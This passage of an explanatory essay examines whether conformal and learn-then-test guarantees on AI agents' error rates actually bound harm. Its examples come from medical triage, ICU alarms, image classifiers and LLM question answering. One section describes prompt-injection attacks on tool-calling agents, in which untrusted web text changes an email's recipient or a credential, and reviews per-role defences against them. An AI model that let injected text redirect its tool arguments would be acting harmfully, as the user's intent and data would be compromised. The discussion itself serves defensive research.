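The paper's introduction describes these as violations of a per-group budget, but the paper reports the error rate over all answered questions. For Qwen that rate averaged 9.9 per cent, so the typical violation was probably small. With the single threshold, the error rate also exceeded the budget in 9 to 11 per cent of trials even when the mix had not changed, more than the permitted 5 per cent.

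Salem and colleagues sorted questions by the model's own confidence, the same score that the threshold uses, which may be open to objection. When they sorted by another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31 to 39 per cent of trials. Separate thresholds for each group mostly prevented these failures but led to more abstentions.

### The same questions with different scores

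Salem and colleagues also tested the same questions while changing only the prompt. Under the original prompt, Qwen erred on 7.3 per cent of the questions it answered. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the threshold stayed the same, it erred on 20.3 per cent. A more formal wording made almost no difference (7.8 per cent), so an engineer can't easily guess which edits are safe. Recalibrating for the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7 per cent, but the model then answered only 36 per cent of the questions instead of 67.

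*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that set coverage in a multi-agent system fell from 90 to 74 per cent when the other agents all asserted a wrong answer. The system's rule for passing uncertain questions to a person still stopped most of the errors that the wrong answer would have caused under plain prediction, but it stopped only a minority of them for the largest single model tested.

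In both experiments the questions themselves were unchanged. A monitor that looks only for unusual inputs would therefore have found nothing wrong.

### A healthy average and an unprotected class

A class that makes up 4 per cent of cases can lose all its set coverage while average coverage falls by at most four percentage points. The average can stay on target if coverage of the other classes is a little higher than necessary. Even without any change in the cases, the set in the hospital example contains the true condition for 90.6 per cent of all patients but for only 18 of the 40 with a collapsed lung, or 45 per cent.

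*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) found a gap of this kind in a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care. About 6 per cent of the cases lacked a usable pulse signal. With a 5 per cent budget, the risk was 7.5 per cent (16 of 213) for these cases and 2.9 per cent (180 of 6,133) for cases with all signals. The counts pool three runs that share some events, so the ratio is uncertain. The system's average risk met the budget every time, so the paper rightly calls the result "the guarantee working as specified".

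*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports a similar result in predictions for Alzheimer's patients and traces it to two errors that cancel out. Coverage was higher than necessary for the majority, whom the models predicted well, and too low for patients who were harder to predict. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset.

A change in the cases can widen such gaps without changing average coverage much. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tested classifiers on images of which 10 per cent were corrupted. Average coverage stayed at 90 per cent, but standard conformal prediction fell short on the kinds of image the classifier often got wrong.

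In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three image-language models that classify a picture by comparing it with text labels. They calibrated each model for 90 per cent coverage on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, then tested it on sketches of the same objects. Average set coverage on the sketches was about 86 per cent for all three models, but coverage was about zero for the worst class and below 70 per cent for 10 to 12 per cent of classes. If true coverage were 90 per cent for every class, almost none would fall below 70 per cent by chance in a test with 50 sketches per class.

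The average held up because the models still recognised many sketches. CLIP's best guess was right for 48 per cent of them, and the set contained the true label for about 98 per cent of those. When the best guess was wrong, the figure was about 75 per cent. Together these give

$$0.48 \times 0.98 + 0.52 \times 0.75 \approx 0.86.$$

Classes that a model rarely recognises benefit little from the first term, and the worst of them do far worse than 75 per cent.

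An engineer would have struggled to identify the failing classes beforehand, because a class's accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs were almost unrelated to its coverage on sketches (rank correlations of 0.06 to 0.19). Raising the target to 99.9 per cent wasn't practical either, since CLIP's sets then held 453 of the 1,000 labels on average and coverage of the worst class still reached only 31 per cent. Larger models were more accurate, but 10 to 13 per cent of classes still had coverage below 70 per cent.

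Coverage can also be low without a change from photographs to sketches. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated and tested CLIP on ordinary photographs of 196 types of car, coverage averaged 90 per cent but was 18 per cent for the worst type. Their audit didn't measure how much damage an agent would do with these prediction sets.

### When a broken guarantee leaves the agent worse off

A broken guarantee doesn't by itself make an agent worse than plain prediction. If the agent acts only on its best guess, its joint risk can't exceed plain prediction's error rate, however much the cases change.

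On the sketches, 18 to 41 per cent of the prediction sets held a single label, depending on the model, and for CLIP that label was right 89.4 per cent of the time. An agent that acted only on CLIP's single-label sets would be wrong on fewer than 5 of every 100 sketches, compared with 52 under plain prediction. On a class with zero coverage, every action it took would be wrong, but plain prediction would do no better there, because the set normally includes the best guess.

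Results on the science questions were similar. Plain prediction exceeded the 10 per cent limit in 98 to 100 per cent of trials even before the mix changed, so the calibrated threshold still reduced the error rate, although it failed in 47 per cent of trials after the change.

Whether total harm rises depends, as before, on the fallback, and a change in the cases can overload it. Suppose that in the invented example reviewers have time for 200 questions, get 10 per cent of those wrong, and every question they don't reach counts as an error:

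| Per 1,000 questions | Half hard | Three quarters hard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by the agent | 68 | 84 |
| Wrong answers by reviewers | 20 | 20 |
| Questions nobody reaches | 100 | 200 |
| Total errors with abstention | 188 | 304 |
| Total errors under plain prediction | 200 | 270 |

The agent was slightly safer than plain prediction and is now less safe. Its own errors rose by 16, while the number of questions it left unanswered rose by 100. Recalibrating would probably make it even less safe, because a stricter threshold would restore the 10 per cent limit by sending more questions to the same reviewers.

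Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower limit on how much any such agent must abstain. Let $\mu$ be the error rate of plain prediction, $\alpha$ the limit on selective risk and $A$ the share of cases on which the agent abstains. Even if plain prediction would have been wrong on every abstained case, $\mu$ is at most $\alpha(1-A) + A$, and so

$$A \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

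If at most 10 per cent of an agent's answers may be wrong, the agent must abstain on at least about 6 per cent of cases when plain prediction has an error rate of 15 per cent, and on at least about 33 per cent when that error rate rises to 40 per cent. These minimums assume that the agent's scores rank cases perfectly. Real scores don't, so the actual share of abstentions would be higher.

Kotte calibrated language models on one dataset and used them on another, for tasks such as finding names in text and answering factual questions. The error rate exceeded the 10 per cent target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the models abstained on almost every case. Plain prediction had error rates of 40 to 84 per cent on the new datasets, so to meet the target any method would have had to abstain on at least a third of the cases, and on more than four fifths in the hardest dataset.

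An agent can keep adjusting its threshold as outcomes arrive. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) proves that such a method reaches its target coverage for prediction sets over long periods, without any assumption about the data. A version that Kotte adapted for abstention also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers. Those failures may partly reflect a mistake in the update rule printed in Kotte's paper, which lowers the confidence threshold after an error and so would make the agent abstain less. When the data changed gradually, the adaptive version cut violations from 15 of 25 configurations to 1.

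### Does a certificate lead people to drop other checks?

A guarantee can also raise harm by changing what people do. Return to the mix with three quarters hard questions, and suppose that reviewers now have time for every abstention and still get 10 per cent wrong. A colleague also double-checks each answer the agent gives and catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones. The remaining errors per 1,000 questions are:

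| | With the double-check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | 108 | 270 |
| Agent with abstention | 74 | 124 |

The abstaining agent is safer than plain prediction if both have the double-check or neither does. But if a manager drops the check because the new agent has a certificate, errors rise from 108 to 124. They would also rise with the original mix, from 80 to 98, so relying too much on a guarantee can do harm even while the guarantee holds.

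Giving the agent more autonomy can also invalidate the guarantee that justified doing so. For example, an agent with a good record on refunds might get permission to handle disputed payments as well, which changes the mix of cases. The intensive care alarm system is allowed to suppress alarms only because of its certificate. Without the certificate, every alarm would sound, including those of the patients with no usable pulse signal.

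There is little direct evidence on how often people react this way, and the closest experiment found no clear effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing a €100,000 inheritance through a financial adviser. Some read that an outside agency had certified their automated adviser, and others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly. A third group was told nothing about quality checks, and the rest had a human adviser.

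On average, participants entrusted €56,020 to the mathematically verified adviser, €54,454 to the certified one and €51,673 to the one with no assurance. Neither these differences nor those in trust were statistically significant. The median was €65,000 for the verified adviser and €50,000 for the other two, which suggests an effect, but a rank-based test didn't confirm it. Participants felt they understood the verified adviser better. The money was imaginary, and a proof about software is a different kind of assurance from a statistical error rate.

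Other studies give more, though indirect, reason for concern. Tausch and colleagues cite earlier research in which online shoppers relied too heavily on website assurance seals and misread them. In one case, a seal that vouched for a shop's business and security practices raised people's expectations of the shop's products.

People are also poor at noticing when an AI's stated confidence is too high. In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26 per cent of participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised the problem. The rate of "misuse", where participants relied on the AI when they should not have, was 41 per cent with the overconfident AI and 28 per cent with a well-calibrated one.

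People don't seem to place unusual trust in conformal prediction sets. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports the image-labelling experiment that Hullman's blog post described, which asked 600 participants how much they would pay to use their display again. They offered about the same for prediction sets as for ordinary predictions, and if anything slightly undervalued the sets. Participants tended to rely too much on the model's predictions even when its probabilities were poorly calibrated. None of these studies measured whether an organisation removes a safeguard or gives an agent more permissions after getting a statistical guarantee.

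## Guarantees that bound harm itself, and what they cost

A guarantee is less likely to mislead people when it bounds the harm they care about. Several methods therefore keep the statistics of conformal risk control and learn-then-test, but count a different event, cover a different group or compare the agent with a different alternative. Each method addresses a particular mismatch between error rates and harm.

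### Harmful actions as a share of severe cases

In the hospital example, a 5 per cent cap on joint risk would let the program mistreat all 40 patients with a collapsed lung. Li and Yu, who compared prediction sets with the Bayes action on medical images, cap the severe-case miss rate directly:

$$P\big(a(X) \in A_H \mid Y \in Y_H\big) \le \delta$$

Here $Y_H$ is the set of severe conditions and $A_H$ is the set of actions that count as harmful for them. Only severe cases enter the denominator, so correct decisions about healthy patients can't lower the rate.

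The method first generates a family of candidate policies. Each candidate chooses a prediction set for every image, with a penalty if the set would lead to a harmful action. The penalty grows with the predicted probability of a severe condition. The method then tests on separate data whether each candidate has set coverage of at least 95 per cent and a miss rate of at most $\delta$. It certifies the candidates that pass both tests and selects the one with the lowest modelled loss. If none passes, it still selects a policy and reports the observed error rates, but issues no certificate.

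The tests assume that the cases of each condition are independent draws from one distribution, and that the mix of conditions matches that in the calibration data. This method cut the miss rate on the chest X-rays to 0.54 per cent, but it tripled the modelled loss compared with the version without the penalty, because more patients received treatment or tests that didn't suit them.

### A separate budget for each kind of tool argument

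When a software agent sends an email, text from a web page may reasonably influence the body but should never set the recipient. A guarantee that averages over all the arguments of a tool call treats the two alike. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give each argument a role, such as target, credential or content, and each role its own threshold and budget:

$$V(r) = P(\text{violated and allowed} \mid \text{role} = r) \le \alpha(r)$$

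An argument is violated if untrusted text changed it against the user's intent. An overall budget for violations gives rare roles little protection, just as a cap on joint risk does for rare severe cases. Targets made up about 12 per cent of the arguments in the paper's data, so an overall budget of 1 per cent could allow violations in about 8 per cent of targets if every violation fell on a target. In one test, a gate with an overall budget of 10 per cent had a violation rate of 2.9 per cent, yet it let through every target that an attacker had changed.

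With a budget of 1 per cent for targets, the separate thresholds let through violations in 0.0 to 0.3 per cent of targets, depending on the language model. Four methods with a single threshold let through as many as 21.2 per cent. The separate thresholds also blocked much more legitimate work, with utility of 9.4 to 14.9 per cent, compared with up to 43 per cent for the single thresholds. These figures come from a detector that could see the attacker's text, which no deployed detector could do.

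The guarantee assumes that arguments with the same role are exchangeable, although those from the same run may be correlated. It also depends on how common attacks are, because $V(r)$ counts unattacked arguments too. In the benchmarks, 85 to 94 per cent of the targets were attacked. If only 1 per cent were attacked in everyday use, an agent could let every attack succeed and still meet a 1 per cent budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore describe a version calibrated only on attacked arguments.

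### Groups that depend on what the agent chooses to measure

Some agents decide how much information to collect before they answer. A program might diagnose a heart attack from one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or ask for more leads first. In Baghi (2026), in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*, the system is called RouteCert, and its guarantee holds separately for each set of inputs $S$ with which the agent may stop:

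$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answers, stopped with inputs } S) \le \alpha \quad \text{for each } S$$

This guarantee caps selective risk within each group, with a stated confidence. However, the agent's own choices determine the groups. Suppose it sends a case to a special group whenever the true label's score exceeds the calibrated threshold, then uses the same threshold to build prediction sets there. Every set in that group leaves out the true label, so coverage there is zero, even though the threshold is valid over all cases. RouteCert avoids this by choosing its measurements without using any calibrated threshold. Alternatively, an engineer can fix a list of complete policies in advance and test every combination of policy and group. Both approaches assume independent draws from one distribution.

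Baghi tested three rules for choosing the next input on recordings with text, sound and video. The cap was 10 per cent, and the table gives the risk in the worst group:

| Rule for choosing the next input | One threshold for all groups | One threshold per group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Most information gained | 12.5% | 2.6% |
| RouteCert | 12.8% | 3.4% |

All three rules exceeded the cap with a single threshold and stayed within it with a separate threshold for each group. The guarantee for each group kept the risk down, and the choice of what to measure made little difference.

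Salem and colleagues found something similar with their language models, requiring the cap on selective risk to hold in every group at once. On school science questions, two of the three models never exceeded the error limit in 500 resampled trials. When the groups no longer separated questions by difficulty, violations returned to about 11 per cent of trials. Removing the statistical correction for testing several groups had almost no effect. With separate thresholds, the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points, and on a harder benchmark one of the two models abstained on everything. The full proof applies to a version that uses separate calibration data for each level of the hierarchy, but the version they ran by default reuses the data.

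In the RouteCert table, "risk" means disagreement with a reference model that sees all the inputs, and that model was right only about half the time. In another test on the same recordings, 3.5 per cent of RouteCert's answers disagreed with the reference, but 45.8 per cent were wrong. When Baghi calibrated against the true labels instead, the system answered nothing, which was the right outcome because no threshold could meet the cap.

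The ECG test used cardiologists' diagnoses as the labels. The agent answered for 71.2 per cent of 1,904 patients and was wrong on 7.4 per cent of those, and all three stages of measurement met the 10 per cent cap. But among patients with a heart attack, it answered for 53.5 per cent and was wrong about a third of those, so its severe-case miss rate was about 18 per cent. The guarantee grouped patients by the number of leads rather than by disease, which determined the harm.

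### A minimum acceptance rate

An agent can meet almost any cap on errors by hardly ever acting. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* therefore combines the cap with a floor. With $A$ equal to 1 when the agent acts and $L$ as its loss, it requires

$$\frac{E[AL]}{E[A]} \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad E[A] \ge \pi_{\min}$$

to hold together with a stated confidence. It also gives a lower limit for the utility introduced earlier, $E[Av - c(1-A)]$, where accepted cases earn $v$ and abstentions lose $c$. The proof assumes independent draws, with separate data for training, for choosing candidate thresholds and for certifying them. On one collection of images, the method certified acceptance rates 22 percentage points beyond those that a cruder bound allowed. On another, the cruder bound did better.

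If no threshold meets both requirements, the method returns "infeasible". Sometimes no other method could meet them either. For example, if plain prediction is wrong 40 per cent of the time, Kotte's limit rules out handling 70 per cent of scans under a 10 per cent cap. A hospital that needs the program to handle that many would learn before deployment that it can't.

The utility can't show whether abstaining is safer than plain prediction. Neither $v$ nor $c$ can be negative, so an agent that acts on every case always scores at least as high as one that abstains on some. Errors count only through the cap. For the utility to measure total harm, $v$ would have to be minus the harm of the action, and $c$ the harm of the fallback in that case. The statistical method would probably still work, since it only requires values within a known range. Finding out how much harm each abstention does would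 be harder.

### Calibrating the decision instead of the prediction

A valid prediction set can lead to a harmful action, so another approach is to leave out the set and calibrate the decision. Jordan Lekeufack and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name conformal decision theory. Suppose a robot has a setting $\lambda$ for how cautiously it moves near people, and each step has a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1. After every step, the robot adjusts the setting:

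$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + k(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

A loss above the target $\alpha$ makes it more cautious and a loss below the target makes it less so. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ steps gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{kT}.$$

If $\lambda$ stays within fixed limits, the last term shrinks towards zero and the average loss approaches the target. This doesn't require exchangeability, but some setting must be cautious enough to bring the losses down, because otherwise $\lambda$ would keep rising. The robot also learns only from losses that have already happened, which is acceptable for near misses but not for fatal collisions.

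For treatment decisions, the bound on harm by Jin and Egami also applies to the decision itself, here a rule $\hat\pi$:

$$P\big(Y(\hat\pi(X)) < Y(0)\big) \le \alpha$$

$Y(0)$ is the person's outcome without treatment. With data from a randomised experiment and outcomes that are either good or bad, the bound holds for any sample size and any predictive model, however poor. Because it caps a joint risk, it has the same weakness as other such caps. Treating a random 5 per cent of people would satisfy a 5 per cent limit even if the treatment harmed everyone who received it.

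### An existing policy as the fallback

The methods so far don't measure what happens to the people on whom the agent abstains. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026), those people receive whatever an existing policy $\omega$ prescribes, and the guarantee covers the whole system. The task is to learn from past data which of two treatments to give. The method finds the rule with the best estimated results and collects other rules that look nearly as good. For each of these, it builds a candidate that abstains where that rule disagrees with the best one. It then uses a second part of the data to pick the most promising candidate.

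If $V$ is the average outcome for everyone, the hospital adopts the combined policy $\hat\pi$ only if a statistical test supports

$$V(\hat\pi) - V(\omega) > 0.$$

Of the quantities in this section, this one comes closest to comparing total harm, because both averages include every patient. However, the baseline is the existing policy rather than plain prediction. The average may also improve while results get worse for a small group. The method assumes that past treatment choices depended only on recorded characteristics and that each treatment had a real chance of being chosen for every kind of patient.

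Sawarni and colleagues used synthetic data to compare the abstaining method with plain empirical optimisation, which adopts the rule with the best estimated results and never abstains. Plain optimisation did better with 500 records or fewer. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method found an improvement more often and improved outcomes by more. It also kept the rate of false improvements at or below the intended 5 per cent over more than 2,000 repetitions.

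Both methods had to pass the same kind of test against the existing policy, so the experiment shows the effect of abstaining, not of having a guarantee. With few records, the abstaining method was probably at a disadvantage because it splits the data one more time and corrects for testing five candidates instead of one.

### Whether the guarantee makes a cautious threshold safer

A certificate doesn't change a threshold's effects, so a guaranteed method can make an agent safer only if it leads someone to choose a better threshold or to leave the agent switched off.

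In the debate experiment, Wang and colleagues also tested two rules whose thresholds they tuned on the calibration data. The table adds these to the conformal rule and the hand-set threshold. The models agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions and on the right answer to 3,434, which gives these approximate counts:

| Rule for passing a question to a person | Wrong answers passed on | Right answers passed on |
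|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with more than one answer | 480 (81.9%) | 1,095 (31.9%) |
| Top probability below 0.95, set by hand | 465 (79.4%) | 920 (26.8%) |
| Top probability below a tuned threshold | 467 (79.7%) | 1,150 (33.5%) |
| Entropy above a tuned threshold | 469 (80.0%) | 1,205 (35.1%) |

Entropy measures how widely the models spread their probabilities over the answers. The conformal rule did slightly better than the two tuned rules on both counts. Compared with the hand-set threshold, it caught about 15 more wrong answers but required about 190 more reviews. Even with perfect reviewers, it is safer only if a wrong answer does more harm than about 13 reviews. The coverage guarantee applies only to a round of debate that the designer fixes in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round in which the set contains a single answer.

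Li and Yu's results allow a similar comparison for guarantees about harm. They also applied learn-then-test to a simple action threshold, with no prediction sets. At a budget of 5 per cent, both this method and their own produced certified policies for the X-rays and the skin lesions. These are the results on one split of the data, next to a rule that always takes a safe action:

| Policy | X-rays: miss rate | X-rays: modelled loss | Skin: miss rate | Skin: modelled loss |
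|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets with a harm penalty, certified | 0.50% | 1.080 | 0.47% | 1.631 |
| Single action threshold, certified | 0.68% | 0.954 | 1.01% | 1.193 |
| Always a safe action | 0% | 2.935 | 0% | 1.249 |

Constant caution beat the certified sets on the skin lesions, as it had beaten the other set methods. It also did better on the retinal photographs, with an average modelled loss of 1.415 compared with 1.705 for Li and Yu's method. Their method clearly improved on constant caution only on the X-rays. The modelled losses ignore limits on staff and equipment, so a clinic that couldn't examine everyone might still prefer a more selective policy.

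The single action threshold is a better argument for calibration. It had a lower loss than constant caution on both collections and came with evidence that its miss rate was below 5 per cent. A doctor could have chosen the same threshold by hand, but wouldn't have known whether the data supported it.

### The price in severe cases

That evidence requires many severe cases, even for an agent that never makes a mistake. Suppose an agent's true miss rate is $\delta$. The probability that it makes no errors on $n$ independent severe cases is $(1-\delta)^n$. To conclude from an error-free record that the rate is below $\delta$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of being wrong, the record must be long enough that $(1-\delta)^n \le \eta$. Taking logarithms gives

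$$n \ge \frac{\log \eta}{\log(1-\delta)}.$$

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1 per cent with $\eta$ of 5 per cent requires 299 severe cases if there are no errors, and 473 if there is one. In the hospital example, 4 per cent of patients had a collapsed lung, so finding 299 cases would mean labelling about 7,500 scans.

Testing more candidate policies increases the number of error-free cases that a guarantee requires. Li and Yu ran five tests on each of their 2,394 candidates for the X-rays: one for set coverage, one for all severe cases together and one for each of the three severe conditions. To keep the probability of any false claim across all 11,970 tests at 5 per cent, they allowed each test a probability of about 4 in a million. The formula then requires 1,233 severe cases without an error, and they had 366.

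The required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so almost 12,000 tests increased it about fourfold. Choosing a single candidate in advance would have reduced it to 459, still more than the 366 available. That candidate also made four errors on those cases, compared with two for the policy selected from the full family.

The outcomes for the different claims were:

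| Claim about the miss rate for | Severe cases available | Needed for 1% | Needed for 5% | Result at 1% | Result at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, all severe conditions | 366 | 1,233 | 242 | not certified | certified |
| Skin, both cancers counted as severe | 344 | 1,015 | 199 | not certified | certified |
| Skin, melanoma only | 302 | 1,015 | 199 | refused | certified |
| Skin, squamous-cell carcinoma only | 42 | 1,015 | 199 | refused | refused |
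| Retinas, two most severe grades | 65 | 918 | 180 | not certified | not certified |

None of the separate claims for the three X-ray conditions passed either. For the X-rays, the observed miss rate on the test images was about half a per cent, but the calibration data allowed a rate as high as 4.69 per cent, so they did not guarantee a rate of 1 per cent or less. The policy made no errors on the 42 squamous-cell carcinomas, but the data allowed a miss rate as high as 21.6 per cent.

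Looser limits need less data. With a cap of 10 per cent and 90 per cent confidence, RouteCert needs 22 answers without an error in each group, the same minimum as for learn-then-test in the hospital. With 20 candidate policies and eight groups, the minimum rises to 71, or to 42 if RouteCert tests the policies in a fixed order. A guarantee that holds only on average also needs less data. Rahman and colleagues need at least 99 arguments of a given role to set a 1 per cent budget for that role.

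They had fewer credentials than even that, at most 22 in any calibration set. The smallest budget they could have guaranteed for credentials, averaged over calibration sets, was between 6.7 and 63.6 per cent, depending on the language model. They therefore pool the rarest roles with other high-risk ones. This restores a guarantee for the pool, but the average can again hide a credential leak. A separate guarantee would be most valuable for rare and very harmful events, but these also have the least data to support one.

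### What calibration cannot supply

More data would not settle what counts as harm. Five clinicians defined the harmful actions for Li and Yu's experiments, and for the X-rays they counted only taking no action on an abnormal scan. Giving antibiotics to a patient with COVID-19 has a modelled loss of 7 out of 10 but doesn't count towards the miss rate, so a program that gave antibiotics to every COVID-19 patient would have a miss rate of zero on those patients.

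The sizes of the losses matter too. When Li and Yu halved the losses for harmful actions on severe X-ray cases, the miss rate rose from 0.54 to 3.05 per cent, and no candidate met the 1 per cent budget even on the observed cases. They also tried adding an option to refer the patient to a person, which they counted as harmless:

| Loss assigned to a referral | Patients referred | Severe-case miss rate |
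|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 0.36% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.14% |

The number assigned to a referral can determine whether the program makes any decisions. The miss rates exclude mistakes by the people who receive the referrals. Such mistakes were common in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

A definition of harm also needs labels, and the guarantee is only as accurate as those labels. If reviewers overlook one harmful action in five, a certified harm rate of 1 per cent may really be 1.25 per cent. Labels for harm are often harder to obtain than labels for errors. Anyone can check whether an agent emailed the right address, but it may take months to find out that a leaked document caused damage.

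Some of the necessary information doesn't exist in any record. Suppose that in a large randomised trial 70 per cent of treated patients recover and 60 per cent of untreated ones do. The treatment may have helped 10 per cent and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40 per cent and harmed 30 per cent, who would have recovered without it. Even a larger trial couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

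Jin and Egami address this with proxies that a trial can record. A treated patient can have been harmed only if the outcome was bad, and an untreated patient could have been harmed by treatment only if the outcome was good. Counting every such patient as possibly harmed gives an upper limit on harm. The method uses whichever group gives the lower limit for patients of a given kind. In the example, that limit is 30 per cent, so the rule may withhold a treatment that harms nobody.

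The same gap affects measuring whether abstaining helped, because the measurement depends on what the agent would have done in the cases it declined. For a diagnosis, a hospital can compare the program's unused prediction with the patient's true condition. When a gate blocks a payment or a robot stops halfway, nobody sees what the action would have led to. An engineer could find out by letting the agent act on a random sample of the cases it would normally decline. This is reasonable when the agent is sorting toy food but hard to justify when a single error could kill someone.
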